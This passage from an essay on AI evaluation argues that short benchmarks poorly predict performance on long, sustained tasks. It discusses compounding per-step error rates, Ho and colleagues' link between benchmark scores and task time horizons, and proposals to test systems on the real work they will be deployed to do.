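$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

of attempts. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. On a test with 100 separate questions, these two systems would typically get 99 and 100 right, and most people would call them equal. The calculation is too pessimistic for a system that checks its work, but whether a system notices its own mistakes is another thing that short questions rarely test.

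Longer trials also reveal failures that nobody would think to test for in a short one, such as Astra spending hours farming potatoes in Minecraft.

One possible reply is to put longer tasks on the list. The bet between Marcus and Brundage includes writing 10,000 lines of code and Pulitzer-calibre books, and the harder Metaculus question includes holding a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car. However, these tasks take more effort to run and judge, so a list can't contain many of them.

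Hendrycks and colleagues defend short tests differently, arguing that they can reveal why a system fails at long tasks. A two-day test is enough to show that a system can't store new memories, without waiting for it to fail at a two-month project. This works for weaknesses that someone has thought to test, but it can't show that a system with no known weakness would finish the project.

Ho and colleagues have statistical evidence that short and long tasks are related. They compared their capability scores for models with the models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a certain success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and tested it on the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks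 usually did worse, with a median of 62%.

A model's results on ordinary benchmarks are a good guide to how long a task it can handle, at least within the range researchers have tested. But newer models tend to be better at everything, and two things that both improve over time will correlate even if they have little to do with each other. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That is far beyond the roughly three hours the same line gives for GPT-5, and a relationship that holds for tasks of a few hours may not hold for tasks that take months.

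*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* based its sceptical case partly on how badly AI did at ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy. If the forecasters on Metaculus are right about this year's scores, that argument no longer works. The objection about sustained work still applies, because ARC-AGI-2 also consists of short puzzles.

Burnell and colleagues accept the objection in part. They recommend testing a system on the work it will do before anyone deploys it, and using the short tests to explain why it fails. An accounting firm, for example, could have a system close a month's books from start to finish alongside a human accountant. The firm would learn a lot about how well the system keeps books, but much less about whether it could run a laboratory.
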